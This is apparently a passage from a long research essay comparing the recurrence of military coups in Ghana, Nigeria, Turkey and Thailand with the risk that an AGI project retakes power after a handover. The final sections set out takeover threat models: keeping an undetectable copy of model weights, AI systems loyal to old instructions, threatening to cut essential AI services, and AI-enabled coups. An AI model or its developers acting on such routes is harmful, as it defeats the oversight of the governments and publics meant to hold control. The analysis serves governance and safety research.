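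The lasting features alone could produce the pattern. Suppose that 50 weak countries each have a 10% chance of a coup every year, 50 strong countries each have a 1% chance, and coups have no effect on later coups. After ten years, a researcher who cannot tell weak countries from strong ones compares those that have had a coup with those that have not. The countries with a past coup have a risk of about 9% in the next year, and the others about 3.5%. Past coups seem to multiply the risk by two and a half, but only because most of the countries that have had one are weak.

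Researchers have tried several ways to separate the two processes. The simplest is to measure the weakness and hold it constant. Goemans and Marinov do this for income, growth and regime type, and past coups are still the strongest predictor. But the method works only for weaknesses that somebody has measured, and there is little agreement on which ones matter. *Power Dynamics and Coup Attempts* reports that scholars have proposed about a hundred causes of coups. Gassebner, Gutmann and Voigt tested 66 of them in 2016, in three million combinations.

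Londregan and Poole modelled coups and income together, because poverty and coups might each cause the other. They still found that a coup made further coups more likely. They found little evidence that coups slowed growth, so in their data one coup seems to have led to the next without first making the country poorer. The Globalist, by contrast, describes a trap in which instability also holds back growth and so keeps countries poor. Joint estimates like Londregan and Poole's depend on assumptions about which factors affect coups but not income, and which affect income but not coups. A weakness that affects neither income nor growth, such as a divided officer corps, could still produce the finding that one coup makes others more likely.

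Another method compares countries where coups succeeded with countries where they failed. Both had officers willing to try, so a later difference between them is more likely to come from the coup's success. The comparison would be fair if chance decided which coups succeeded, but it mostly doesn't. Coups by generals succeed more often than those by captains, and an army whose generals plot may differ in other ways.

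Belkin and Schofer accept that past coups can be a sign of risk, but they object to measuring risk by past coups alone. Syria last had a successful coup in 1970 and France in 1958, so a count of recent coups would have rated both as safe when they wrote, though few specialists would have called Syria safe. Its rulers prevented coups by filling the army with men from their own group, paying for loyalty and setting rival forces to watch each other. A count of past coups also cannot explain a country's first, such as the Turkish republic's in 1960. Belkin and Schofer's own index combines the strength of civil society, the legitimacy of the regime and past coups. They report that it predicts attempts well, but because it includes past coups, it cannot show whether those coups caused later attempts.

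LSE's *Can we predict which countries are most at risk of a coup*, which reports a student project covering 150 countries over four decades, comes closest to testing retained capacity directly. It finds that the military's influence in government is the strongest predictor, more than six times as important as the next. A recent coup is among the other three main predictors. The result supports the view that an army's position after a handover matters more than the state of the country. But a predictor's importance in a forecast doesn't measure its causal effect, and armies often have influence because they have recently staged a coup. An army with a lot of influence may also have less need for a coup, as in Turkey in 1997 and Thailand after 2019.

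### Officers back the side they expect to win

The statistical studies are mostly about which countries have coups. Singh's *Seizing Power* examines why coups succeed once they begin, using 300 hours of interviews with participants and a dataset of 471 attempts between 1950 and 2000. His answer gives "retained force" a more exact meaning.

*The Not-So-Secret Ingredients of Military Coups* (Orbach 2017), a review of Singh's book, contrasts his account of coups with two older ones. Singh argues that officers on the two sides avoid heavy fighting because they belong to the same army and do not want a civil war. Most of the Ghanaian officers he interviewed said that their politics had little to do with their choice of side. They joined the side that seemed likely to win, partly for their own sake and partly to protect their men. Singh therefore rejects both the view that a coup is a battle, won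 by the stronger or more skilful side, and the view that it is an election, in which each officer supports the side he agrees with.

Singh describes this as a coordination game, in which each player does best by matching what the others do. According to The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing Seizing Power*, he uses a version in which the players prefer different outcomes but would all rather end up on the same side than fight.

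A small example with invented numbers shows why beliefs can outweigh opinions. Suppose that ending up on the winning side is worth 10 to an officer and ending up on the losing side costs him 10. Backing the side he prefers is worth 2 in either case. If he thinks the coup will win with probability $p$ and he likes the government, he joins the coup only if

$$10p - 10(1-p) \;>\; 10(1-p) - 10p + 2$$

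which means that $p$ must be above 55%. An officer who dislikes the government joins if $p$ is above 45%. So when everyone thinks the coup has a 30% chance, both men stay loyal, and when everyone thinks it has a 70% chance, both join. Their opinions matter only in the narrow range between.

Each officer has to think both that the coup will win and that the other officers expect it to. Good Authority's *Anyone planning a coup should read this first* says that Singh draws on Michael Chwe's work on common knowledge, meaning something that everybody knows and knows that everybody else knows. A radio broadcast creates it easily, because each listener can assume that the other barracks heard the same message. Singh therefore advises plotters, in effect, to announce that they have already won instead of explaining why they are right. Generals have an advantage because they can call the other commanders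 and because people are used to obeying them. According to Orbach, Singh finds that coups with higher-ranking leaders are more likely to succeed.

If Singh is right, an army's ability to retake power after a handover depends less on its tanks than on a shared belief about whose orders soldiers will follow in a crisis. That would explain why Rawlings's reputation won soldiers over in 1981 and Aydemir's put them off in 1963, while the Nigerian generals of 1983 could rely on their rank.

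Ghana is not an independent test of the theory, though. Orbach points out that seven of Singh's eight detailed cases come from Ghana and the eighth from the Soviet Union. The Turkish and Nigerian examples are better evidence because they were not among his case studies.

The theory also suggests why coups might recur. A successful coup shows every officer that the others will go along with one, and people remember who led it. *Coordination, Learning, and Coups* (Little 2017) formally models the reverse case, in which a government survives an attempt. Everyone then knows that the government is fairly strong, and officers may stay loyal however unhappy they become, because each expects the others to. Turkey fits this for a while. After İnönü's government defeated two coup attempts by Aydemir, the army removed no government until its top commanders acted together in 1971.

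According to a review in The Strategy Bridge, Singh argues that past coups do not always make further coups easier, because a long record of them can make officers doubt that new plotters will succeed. The reviewer is not convinced, because a respected new leader could blame earlier failures on earlier leaders. Both could be right about different countries, depending on whether officers mostly remember successes or failures.

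Orbach's larger objection is that Singh underrates ideology and civilians. In February 1936 junior officers occupied much of central Tokyo, and some senior officers seemed ready to support them. Once the emperor ordered the army to put the revolt down, nobody important could back it. In Turkey in 2016, plotters captured a television station but still lost after President Erdoğan spoke to the country by phone and crowds surrounded their tanks. These cases count against Singh's claim that civilians hardly matter, but they fit his basic idea better, since the emperor and Erdoğan both changed what officers expected other officers to do. King Bhumibol may have done the same in 1992.

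### What each explanation predicts

Each explanation makes at least one prediction that the others do not.

| Explanation | What it predicts that the others do not | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Poverty | Coups become rarer as incomes rise, even if the army keeps everything it had | Good across countries, but Thailand's coup of 2014 fits badly |
| Bad government | A handover to competent rulers lasts, even next to a strong and ambitious army | Weak across countries, though crises often affected the timing |
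| Habit | If two similar countries each have a plot and only one succeeds, that country has more coups later | Londregan and Poole support it, but hidden weaknesses could produce the same result |
| Retained force as troops and weapons | A smaller or worse-equipped army stages fewer coups | Weak, and Nigeria's shrinking army counts against it |
| Retained force as a belief about who will be obeyed | Risk changes when officers' expectations change, even if income, government and weapons stay the same | Good in Ghana and Turkey, but nobody has measured it across many countries |

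Habit and belief are the hardest to separate, because past coups help shape what officers expect. We can tell them apart when expectations change for another reason, such as when a government replaces the officers whom soldiers expect to follow. If belief is what matters, the government should quickly become safer, however many coups the country has had. Replacing a few commanders should not help much if habit matters in some deeper way, for example because every officer has learned that coups go unpunished.

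Poverty and belief similarly differ in how quickly a government can change them. A government cannot make its country rich within one term, but it can retire thirty generals in a week if they obey.

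## Why did later handovers in Ghana, Nigeria and Turkey hold?

Soldiers last removed a government in Ghana in 1981, in Nigeria in 1993 and in Turkey in 1997, although all three armies kept their troops and weapons. Ghana's 2001 handover and Nigeria's 1999 handover have already lasted far longer than any of the earlier ones that soldiers reversed.

A government can let an army keep its weapons and still change four things: who commands the troops, what officers risk by attempting a coup, what they gain from one compared with staying out, and what they expect other officers to do. Command and expectations mostly affect a coup's chance of success, while risk and gain affect whether it is worth trying. Ghana, Nigeria and Turkey changed different items on this list.

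| | Ghana | Nigeria | Turkey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who commands | Changed in the 1980s and again in 2001 | Changed within days in June 1999 | Changed at the top in 2011 and throughout the army after 2016 |
| What officers risk | Little change for past coups | Loss of a career, but rarely a trial | Changed most |
| What they gain | Former coup-makers and their allies could win elections | The same, even more clearly | Little sign of change |
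| What they expect others to do | Changed after coups failed in 1982 and 1983 | Probably changed, though the alleged plot of 2025 raises doubts | Changed by 2007, but not for everyone |

Thailand, where generals still choose generals, has no settled end to its cycle and so cannot be part of this test.

### Ghana: the coup-maker who became a president

The army had failed to protect Limann, and it was not much safer for Rawlings. His new junta, the Provisional National Defence Council (PNDC), encouraged soldiers to form committees in the barracks that could challenge their officers. Other soldiers tried to overthrow him in November 1982 and June 1983. In the second attempt, men who had fled to Togo crossed back into Ghana, opened the prisons in Accra, seized the radio station and announced that the government had fallen. Loyal troops soon retook the station.

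Rawlings then did much of what Limann had left undone. He curbed the committees and restored officers' authority, which made another rising by corporals less likely. Arnold Quainoo, whom Limann had retired in 1979, commanded the armed forces for much of the 1980s. Rawlings also built up a separate commando force, later called the 64th Infantry Regiment, which guarded him and his government and protected him against his generals. Ghana's troops also served on many UN peacekeeping missions, where allowances were well above ordinary army pay.

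By 1992 foreign donors and Ghanaian campaigners were pressing for elections. In April more than 90% of voters approved a new constitution, on a turnout of under half. Its transitional provisions kept the protections of 1979 and extended them to the coup of 1981 and the PNDC's own penalties. They also protected all PNDC members and appointees from liability for anything done or left undone during its rule.

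Although the constitution forgave four past coups, another article made overthrowing it high treason, punishable by death.

Rawlings left the air force and won the presidential election that November with 58% of the vote. Limann, whom he had overthrown, got less than 7%. The opposition alleged fraud and boycotted the parliamentary election, so Rawlings's National Democratic Congress took 189 of the 200 seats. Like Prayut's victory in 2019, this left the coup leader in charge, so it was not a handover. But it meant that for eight years the man soldiers were most likely to follow into a coup was also their lawful commander.

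Rawlings handed over power when he reached the constitution's limit of two terms. His vice-president, John Atta Mills, lost the December 2000 run-off to John Kufuor by 57% to 43%, and Kufuor took office on 7 January 2001. Rawlings was 53 and still had admirers among the soldiers.

Kufuor made his brother, a doctor, minister of defence and appointed a new chief of defence staff. The government took the 64th Regiment off presidential guard duty and moved some of its commandos to other units, though how many is unclear. The regiment survived as part of the regular army. Unlike Limann, Kufuor kept most of Rawlings's soldiers on the payroll and changed who gave them orders, which left them with less of a grievance and fewer chances to organise.

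In August 2002 Rawlings called for "positive defiance" of the government, and security officers questioned him. No unit moved to support him. This is a weak test of his influence, since he may not have wanted military support, but in 1981 the soldiers at the main camp in Accra had joined his side because of his name alone.

The new government also respected his indemnity. The National Reconciliation Commission could hear victims and recommend compensation, but it could not prosecute, and Rawlings testified before it in 2004. Courts jailed several of his former ministers for causing financial loss to the state, but nobody went on trial for the coups. His party had enough seats to make it difficult to get around the indemnity clauses, and it had a realistic chance of governing again. Its candidate, Mills, won the presidency in 2008, and power passed between the two main parties again in 2017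 and 2025. Rawlings's allies could therefore return to power through elections, which was much easier than staging a coup.

Some Ghanaians have still plotted coups. In January 2024 a court sentenced six people to death, three of them soldiers, over a plot that the authorities had uncovered in 2019. The group relied partly on home-made weapons, which suggests it had little support from officers with access to better ones.

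Command, gain and expectations all changed in Ghana, while the risk attached to past coups hardly changed. Another explanation for why the handover held is that Ghana depended heavily on Western donors and applied for debt relief in 2001, and a coup would have endangered that money. If Goemans and Marinov are right about aid, such a country would have fewer coups even if its army had stayed the same. Both explanations are probably partly true, and Ghana's case alone is not enough to separate them.

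### Nigeria: 93 officers and a weekend

General Abacha died suddenly on 8 June 1998 while preparing to become a civilian president. His successor, General Abdulsalami Abubakar, freed political prisoners, including Obasanjo, whom Abacha had jailed in 1995. Abiola, the winner of the annulled 1993 election, died in custody a month after Abacha. Abubakar organised elections and handed over to Obasanjo on 29 May 1999, less than a year after taking power.

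By then, governing had badly damaged the army's reputation. According to *Moves To Clean Up Military* (1999), a report by the UN news service IRIN, Abubakar published a list before leaving office of assets worth more than $1 billion that the state had seized from Abacha's family and top aides. This fits Nordlinger's argument that officers care about the army as an institution, and probably made the next step easier.

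About two weeks after his inauguration, Obasanjo retired the officers who had held political posts under the juntas. *All eyes on Magashi (2)* (Teniola, 2019) quotes his account. He asked the armed forces for a list of everyone who had taken part in a coup or benefited from one by becoming a governor or minister, and they compiled it without knowing what it was for. On a Friday, 93 officers received six hours' notice of retirement and orders not to spend that night in uniform or in barracks. The service councils ratified the retirements on the Monday.

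Other sources differ on the total or on who it includes. *The politics of stable civil-military relations* also gives 93 but includes police officers, and GSDRC, a research service on governance and development, summarises a paper that gives about 100. IRIN reported about 149 at the time. An Agence France-Presse story reprinted in Probe International's *With sackings and probes, Obasanjo shakes up Nigeria* (1999) gives some 150 over three days. Most likely, 93 officers were removed on the first day and more followed, but the sources may simply disagree.

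Obasanjo thought a constitutional ban on coups could not work, because only plotters who fail are punished for treason. Those who succeed take over the presidency and decide what the law is. Obasanjo tried instead to remove potential plotters from the army, writing that an officer out of uniform and barracks is "like a fish out of water".

The speed of the removals probably mattered as much as the choice of officers. To resist, the officers Obasanjo removed would have needed to learn, within a few hours on a Friday, who else had received a notice, which of them would refuse to go, and whether their troops would still follow them. They lost their commands before they could have coordinated. Obasanjo, a former head of state and civil war general, also knew the army far better than Shagari, who had left a similar group of officers in place, perhaps for fear of a coup.

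He also left them something to gain by accepting. The purge did not bar them from public life, and some later became governors, members of parliament, ministers or ambassadors. Bashir Magashi, who took command of the Brigade of Guards in Abacha's reshuffle of September 1993, lost his commission in 1999 and became defence minister twenty years later. Muhammadu Buhari, who appointed him, had led the 1983 junta and been elected president in 2015.

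The risks officers faced changed less. Obasanjo set up a panel to investigate human rights abuses since 1984, but Buhari, Babangida and Abubakar declined to appear before it. The army also kept much of its standing. *The politics of stable civil-military relations* notes that Nigeria's defence ministry received the largest allocation in the supplementary budget for the second half of 1999. Sadeeq Shehu, a former air force officer, writes in *Making Military Reform and Civilian Oversight a Reality in Nigeria* that decades of military rule left the armed forces used to doing as they pleased without being questioned.

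Obasanjo credits the retirements with ending Nigeria's coups. He is judging his own decision, and several other things changed around the same time. Abacha had discredited military rule, Western governments had become less tolerant of juntas, and rising oil prices soon gave civilians more money to spend. Still, the retirements are the best evidence from these countries that a government can quickly replace its commanders without disbanding the army, as long as most officers obey the order.

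### The alleged plot of 2025

On 18 October 2025 the Nigerian military announced the arrest of 16 officers. It first blamed indiscipline and frustration over failed promotions, and dismissed talk of a coup (ThisDay, *Military Begins Closed-Door Trial of Alleged Coup Plotters, Bars Journalists from Venue*, 2026). The president's office also rejected reports linking the arrests to the cancellation of that month's Independence Day events (Semafor, *Nigeria to try military officers accused of planning coup last year*, 2026). Six days after the announcement, President Bola Tinubu replaced the chief of defence staff, General Christopher Musa, and the heads of the army, navy and air force.

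In January 2026 the military changed its account and said it had stopped a plot to overthrow the government. According to Africanews' *Court martial of Nigerian officers over coup plot to resume in May* (2026), the plotters had reportedly chosen 1 October 2025, Independence Day. A court martial of 36 serving personnel opened behind closed doors on 24 April. Prosecutors are trying six other people in the Federal High Court, including a retired major general, a retired naval captain and a police inspector. All six pleaded not guilty.

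Little about the plan is public, and most of that comes from the civilian trial. The alleged leader, Colonel Mohammed Ma'aji, is not known to have commanded any of the units around the capital. *Court admits FG's evidence against six alleged coup plotters* (Nnochiri, 2026) describes a recording in which a maintenance worker at the presidential villa said that Ma'aji offered him money to recruit 18 or 19 people inside, including soldiers and intelligence staff, and that the group discussed cutting the villa's electricity. An imam said that the plotters had recruited him to pray that the plan would not leak. If these statements are accurate, the plotters were trying to buy access to the villa, which Nigeria's generals in 1983 and 1993 could order troops to enter.

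Their accuracy is disputed. The accused in both trials say investigators coerced them. Omonobi's *Military Postpones Ruling in Alleged Coup Plot Trial Against Tinubu* (2026) reports that some officers told the court martial they had copied out or signed statements that intelligence officials had already prepared. The court martial postponed its ruling on those statements four times, most recently to 5 October 2026. A week after that date, defence lawyers refused to interview their clients because an intelligence official was sitting in, according to Naija News' *Alleged Coup* (2026). No verdict was public by then. In the civilian trial, the judge admitted the defendants' statements on 5 November, ruling that the defendants had not shown coercion. Hearings are due to resume on 7 December. Legalbrief reports that Femi Falana, a human rights lawyer, argues that the constitution gives the Federal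 High Court sole jurisdiction over treason and wants the government to end the military trial.

Musa, the general whom Tinubu replaced, has since become defence minister. In September 2026 he said that the plot was genuine and the men had joined it for money, according to Adekanye's *Coup Plot Real, Suspects Now On Trial, Says Defence Minister* (2026). He has an interest in that explanation, since it makes the plotters look like isolated opportunists. But money and blocked promotions both concern what officers gain, which Obasanjo's purge addressed more for those who left the army than for those who stayed. Coups elsewhere in West Africa since 2020 may also have led some Nigerian officers to expect others to follow them.

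### Turkey: law first, commanders later

Turkey's last handover was in 1983. Civilians later gradually removed the generals' means of supervising governments, beginning when Turkey was trying to join the European Union. The Justice and Development Party (AKP), a conservative party that grew out of Erbakan's movement, came to power in 2002 and continued the process under Recep Tayyip Erdoğan.

| Date | Change in the law | What it took from the army |
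|---|---|---|
| 2001 | Civilians gained a majority on the National Security Council, and the cabinet no longer had to give its decisions priority | The lawful method of 1997 |
| 2003–04 | The council's secretariat lost its executive powers and gained its first civilian head | Its staff for supervising ministries |
| 2010 | Voters repealed the immunity of the 1980 junta, with 58% in favour | Confidence that an exit guarantee would last |
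| 2013 | Parliament limited the army's duty under Article 35 to threats from abroad | Its usual legal excuse for intervening |

On 27 April 2007, while parliament was choosing a president, the General Staff posted a statement on its website warning that it would defend secularism. The AKP's candidate was Abdullah Gül, another former member of Erbakan's party. Demirel had resigned within hours of a similar message in 1971, but Erdoğan's government replied the next day that the chief of general staff answered to the prime minister. After the Constitutional Court blocked Gül's election for lack of a quorum, the government called an early general election, in which the AKP raised its share of the vote from 34% to 47%. Gül became president that August. The army was as well armed as before, but its threat failed because neither the government nor, apparently, the generals expected troops to act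 on it.

Prosecutors then began putting officers on trial for plotting. In the largest case, Sledgehammer, a court convicted more than 300 officers in 2012 of planning a coup in 2003. Some of the digital documents supposedly written in 2003 showed signs of having been made with software released several years later. The prosecutions relied on police and prosecutors linked to Fethullah Gülen, a preacher whose movement was then allied with the AKP. That alliance broke down in 2013. The Constitutional Court found in 2014 that the trial had been unfair, and a court acquitted the defendants in a retrial in 2015.

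In July 2011, while the trials continued, the chief of general staff and the heads of the army, navy and air force all resigned in a dispute about the jailed officers. Erdoğan replaced them within days and stayed in office, whereas in 1971 four commanders acting together had forced out a prime minister.

The trials raised the risk that officers faced but hardly rewarded obedience, since many of those in prison had probably plotted nothing. They also opened senior posts to other officers, some of whom joined the 2016 coup attempt. The 2010 repeal of the indemnity allowed a court to sentence Kenan Evren to life in prison in 2014, though he died before his appeal was over. Future plotters now know that an indemnity can be repealed after thirty years, which may discourage coups but also gives any future junta a reason to stay in office.

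### July 2016 and what followed

Yaprak Gürsoy argues that the reforms had brought Turkey's laws close to a democratic framework and made the army look as if it had left politics. But on 15 July 2016, part of the army seized bridges and attacked parliament, and more than 200 civilians died. The government blames followers of Gülen, who denied any involvement. In *Turkey after the coup attempt*, Haugom (2016) thought it more likely that a mixed group of officers with different motives took part.

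Turkey's 2016 coup attempt failed partly because most commanders did not join it, and their refusals became public while the outcome was still uncertain. MERIP's *Turkey in a Tailspin* (2016) puts more weight on the plotters' incompetence, which it says was all that saved Turkey's leaders from arrest or death. Above all, the plotters failed to shut down broadcasters and the internet, so Erdoğan could reach his supporters by video call. If this account is right, fifteen years of legal reform did little to protect those leaders. But a coup backed by the whole chain of command, like Evren's in 1980, could have survived those mistakes much more easily. The earlier changes had probably made such a coup unlikely, though they did not stop a faction from trying.

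The government then changed the army's command directly. By September 2017 it had discharged about 7,500 military personnel, including more than 4,200 officers, according to Turkey Analyst (2017). The number of generals and admirals fell by 38% in a year, while total personnel fell by only 7.8%. The government also disbanded the Presidential Guard Regiment, which had joined Aydemir's revolt in 1962. An emergency decree moved the gendarmerie and coast guard to the interior ministry, and the police received more heavy weapons, according to SWP (2023), a German research institute. A general planning a coup today would have to account for armed police and gendarmes outside his command.

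Under the presidential system that began in July 2018, the president also gained the power to appoint the chief of general staff and the force commanders, and to approve other senior appointments. Carnegie Endowment's *The Army of One* (2018) says that decrees attached the general staff directly to the president's office, while NoonPost, a news site, places it under the defence minister in the structure still in force in 2026. Demirel had asked in 1990 for the general staff to be put under the defence minister. Under either arrangement, the president chooses the commanders.

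### Who can remove the commander?

Critics of these changes say that Turkey moved control of armed force from the generals to one politician. Haugom (2016), in *The Turkish Armed Forces Restructured*, distinguished civilian political control from democratic control and thought that the government wanted only the first. He warned that the armed forces could become more politicised, with more rivalry between branches and more restless officers. The Middle East Institute, an American think tank, goes further and calls the military the ruling party's "private army", supporting a regime centred on one leader.

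The objection is mostly right. The Turkish government used emergency powers to reorganise the army and to dismiss more than 100,000 public employees, including thousands of judges. Some of the institutions that might have restrained a president lost their independence at the same time as the army lost its ability to remove him. In March 2025 police arrested Ekrem İmamoğlu, the mayor of Istanbul and Erdoğan's strongest rival. But the army's earlier power to remove a president was hardly a democratic check either, because the generals were not accountable to voters.

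Elected presidents command the army in Ghana and Nigeria too, and in both countries a president has given up that command after his party lost an election. Ghana's Kufuor left at the end of his second term although his party had just lost the presidency by less than half a percentage point. Nigeria's Goodluck Jonathan lost the 2015 election to Buhari and conceded by telephone before the official result. Erdoğan has led Turkey since 2003 and has never lost a national election for his own office, so nobody yet knows whether he would hand over command of the army if he did.

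## What would an AGI project still hold after it handed over control?

Later governments in Ghana, Nigeria and Turkey made their armies less dangerous without disarming them. An AGI project that handed over authority would leave its successors with a similar problem, because they would need to know what the project could still do. But it is not obvious why a research project would have governing authority to hand over.

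### How a research project could end up governing

Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026), a short note from a research institute that studies the transition to advanced AI, gives one answer:

1. If developers can make AGI do what they intend, the project has to choose the written instructions that the system will follow, often called a constitution or model specification.
2. The most obvious choice is to give the project's governing board the last word whenever the text is unclear or needs changing. By default, the board then controls the AGI and the later systems that the project builds.
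3. If AI speeds up AI research enough (an "intelligence explosion"), the project soon has systems far beyond human ability.
4. Unless others act quickly to check it, the project could then have a large enough lead to dominate the world.

At that point the project could give power back, for example by publishing its models or passing them to political leaders, but Forethought stresses that this would be the project's own choice. A junta that controls the capital has the same choice, although officers seize power on purpose and a project might gain it as a by-product of research.

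The argument depends on how fast AI improves, how long the improvement lasts, and how well the project can manage without outsiders such as chip makers. Forethought thinks an intelligence explosion is fairly likely but says nobody knows how any of the three would turn out. It also describes futures in which no handover would happen because progress stalls and competitors catch up, governments coordinate, or AI with its own aims takes over. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) makes a similar claim about the extreme case, in which one country, one company or even one person ends up with almost all global power.

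How easily outsiders could restrain a project also depends on what type of organisation runs it. Forethought thinks a private company is the least likely to become a world government, because its own government can watch it and take it over by force. No higher authority could do that to a government project, though other countries could threaten war or withhold chip-making equipment until they got access. Those threats work less well against a group of governments that includes the chip suppliers, so the multilateral project that Forethought prefers would also be the hardest for outsiders to restrain.

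### Why the arrangement should be temporary

Forethought draws some "weakly held" advice from this. It suggests that several democratic governments with fixed, weighted votes should lead the first AGI project, that outsiders should get large benefits and assurances about their sovereignty, and that the arrangement should be interim and time-bound.

Part of the case for involving several governments comes from a simple model in a footnote to the LessWrong copy of *Thoughts on AGI and world government*. In the model, a democracy's leader has a 20% chance of having authoritarian impulses. If four leaders would have to agree before the project could become an autocracy, the chance that all four would want that is 0.2⁴, or about 0.16%. This assumes that the leaders' ambitions are independent and that no leader can take over the project alone. If one country holds the machines and can keep the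 others out, the risk goes back up to 20%, whatever the voting rules are.

Forethought wants the arrangement to be temporary because designing a good world government is very hard, and people would do it better later, with more thought and help from AI. This is a reason to want a handover, but it doesn't show that the people in charge would carry one out. In Nigeria, Gowon and Babangida both set dates for civilian rule and then abandoned or postponed them.

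Forethought's precedent is Intelsat, the international organisation that built the first global satellite communications network. *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (MacAskill and Hadshar, 2025) describes how the United States and its allies signed interim agreements in 1964 and promised to renegotiate them later. The United States began with 60.1% of the votes and a guaranteed minimum of 50.5%. The definitive agreements took effect in February 1973 and capped its share at 40%. They also ended the management role of Comsat, the American company that had run the system, after a transition that lasted until 1979.

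According to an American paper in *Intelsat Documents and Position Papers, 1967-1969*, the interim agreement's deadline of 1 January 1969 was only for a report on the definitive arrangements. The new terms took effect four years later.

Still, the strongest member of Intelsat, the United States, gave up its dominance on terms it had accepted in advance. It probably helped that satellites were of little use for taking that dominance back. Armed forces had their own separate systems, and the network needed ground stations in other countries, so the United States depended on those countries' consent. MacAskill and Hadshar accept that AGI has higher stakes and more important military uses, but they think the comparison is still useful. It is useful for designing the negotiations, but it is much weaker evidence about whether a member that could win by force would respect the result.

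### The draft treaty

The philosopher William MacAskill turned this advice into a concrete plan in Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), which ends with a draft treaty for an "Intelsat for AGI". He says his support for the idea is tentative and the specifics are almost certainly wrong. Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) describes most of this work as closer to work in progress and says the institute does not plan to pursue this line of research further.

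| Matter | What the draft treaty provides |
|---|---|
| Founding members | The United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany |
| End of the interim period | Definitive arrangements within five years of AGI or in 2045, whichever comes first |
| Shares | 52% for the United States, 15% for the other founders together, 10% for countries in good standing, and 23% for later members to buy |
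| Ordinary decisions | A simple majority |
| Major decisions | Two-thirds of the vote |
| Training elsewhere | Members need the project's approval and oversight for any training run above 10²⁷ calculations |
| Computing power | Half in the United States, half in other founding countries |

With 52% of the votes, the United States could make every ordinary decision alone. The series page presents this as a strength, because a project that gives other countries a say on only a few matters is easier to agree on and quicker to run. Those matters include which company builds the AGI, when to deploy or release a model, changes to the treaty, and limits on the AI's instructions. MacAskill suggests those limits should stop the AI from being loyal to any single country or person.

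The two-thirds rule may protect the other founders less than it seems to. MacAskill's summary of his proposal also requires two-thirds of the founding members to agree to major decisions, so four of the nine could block one, but the draft treaty omits this requirement. Companies may also buy part of the 23%, but they get no votes. If their shares were left out of the count and they had bought nearly all of the 23%, the United States alone would have two-thirds of the remaining votes (52 out of 78).

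The draft's rules for the end date also have gaps. The five years start when AI can do essentially all economically useful tasks more cheaply than people at any level of expertise, and an expert committee would settle any dispute about when that had happened. A project could become very powerful before then. The draft also does not say what happens if the members miss the date. Presumably the interim terms would continue, so the member with 52% of the votes would have the least reason to hurry.

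### Safeguards against the strongest member

MacAskill's most direct protections appear in his table of proposals but not in the treaty text. The first is a set of kill switches for the project's data centres, which the leaders of every founding member could use. The second protects the model weights, the numbers that training produces and that anyone needs to run the model. If technically feasible, the project would encrypt the weights and give each founding member a part, and unlocking them would require two-thirds of the founders to agree.

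Forethought says these measures guard against defection by the United States, for example if it took full control of the data centres after creating AGI. So in this plan the strongest founder is the most likely to reverse the handover, as the army was in the handovers above. Nigeria's 1979 constitution only made coups unlawful, whereas these measures are meant to stop the machines from working for whoever seizes them.

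MacAskill concedes in a footnote that the United States plausibly would not accept shared kill switches. He mentions a milder version in which each founder owns a fixed fraction of the chips and can destroy only its own, but then the other founders could not shut down the American chips. Like the juntas that left office from a position of strength, the United States would be the member that most needs restraining and the one most able to refuse it.

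### Six things a project could keep

A project that handed over its formal authority in good faith could still have most of what gave it power.

| What the project could keep | The nearest thing soldiers kept | How close the match is |
|---|---|---|
| Chips and data centres | Barracks and armoured cars near the capital | Close |
| Staff | Officers who went back to ordinary duties | Close, as long as people do the research |
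| Systems that others already use | Posts in ministries and state firms | Close |
| Model weights | Weapons | Loose, because the project can hand over a copy and keep one |
| Unpublished methods | Experience of earlier coups | Loose |
| AI whose instructions it wrote | Commanders whom the junta had appointed | Partly close, because the AI cannot change sides as people do |

Of the things an AGI project might still hold, chips are the most like an army's equipment, because they are in known places and need power and guards. A new authority can locate them and send people to take charge of them, if somebody will obey the order. Myanmar's elected government never tried to take charge of the army's jade mines this way.

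**Staff.** Shagari lost power to officers of the previous junta whom he had kept on. An AGI project's researchers could likewise join the new body and stay loyal to their old leaders. Dismissing them would work less well than dismissing Nigerian officers did in 1999, because an officer who loses his post also loses his battalion, while a dismissed researcher still knows how to train a model.

**Systems that others use.** Myanmar's officers could obstruct the elected government through the department they ran. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) warns that people might come to need AI systems to take part in society, with a handful of companies controlling access. A project that still ran such systems for hospitals, banks or ministries could cause great harm by switching them off, and a government might give in to the threat alone.

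An AGI project could hand over a complete copy of its model weights and keep another, and the new authority could not detect the second copy by examining the first. By contrast, when Thailand's king took over two of the army's regiments, the army no longer had them, and battalions are easier to count than copies of weights.

**Methods.** Soldiers learned from each coup how to carry out the next, but that knowledge was common across most of the barracks. Unlike any army in these cases, a project could have training methods that nobody outside has seen. Even if it destroyed every copy of its weights, it might be able to rebuild the model once it had enough chips.

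**Instructions.** AI systems that follow the project's instructions would carry its choices into the period after the handover, as a junta's appointed commanders and exit constitution do. Human appointees could turn against the people who chose them, as Abacha turned against Babangida, but an AI system might go on following the old instructions until somebody retrained it. The new authority could do that only if it held the weights and knew what to look for.

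Armies also kept an advantage because people believed soldiers would obey their commanders in a crisis. A project might have a similar advantage if ministers suspected that the AI systems in their own offices would side with it, even if the suspicion were wrong.

*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) recommends that a central project write detailed plans for responding to weight theft and internal power grabs. These plans would matter at least as much after a handover, because the people best placed to take the weights might be the ones who had just given up control.

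### Why this could be worse than keeping troops

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that even dictators rely on others to fight, run the offices and do the work, and any of those people may refuse. AI that could replace them would remove this limit. They worry about systems that are loyal to a single leader, openly or in secret, and about a few people having exclusive access to the strongest systems. A single central project makes both problems worse, because the state would depend on one supplier and nobody else would know enough to check its work. Their argument assumes AI far more capable than anything that existed in April 2025.

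Refusals helped defeat the coup attempts of 1962 and 2016 in Turkey. In the AXRP podcast interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson says that soldiers in Ghana once gave power back because the country could not function while so many people were unwilling to cooperate. He does not say which handover he means. The 1979 handover fits partly, since Rawlings's council was struggling to govern, but an elected president was also waiting to take over.

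If Davidson is right, AI would weaken one of the main reasons juntas had for leaving. It would also make retaking power more attractive, because the project's leaders would not need to win over officials and workers afterwards. In the earlier simple model of a plotter's choice, both the chance of success and the value of power would rise.

The project might also grow stronger after handing over control, whereas officers in Fearon and Francois's model are weaker once they leave office. A project that kept its chips and methods could keep improving its systems while its successors were still learning to use the old ones. It might therefore be more willing than a junta to hand over power and more able to take it back.

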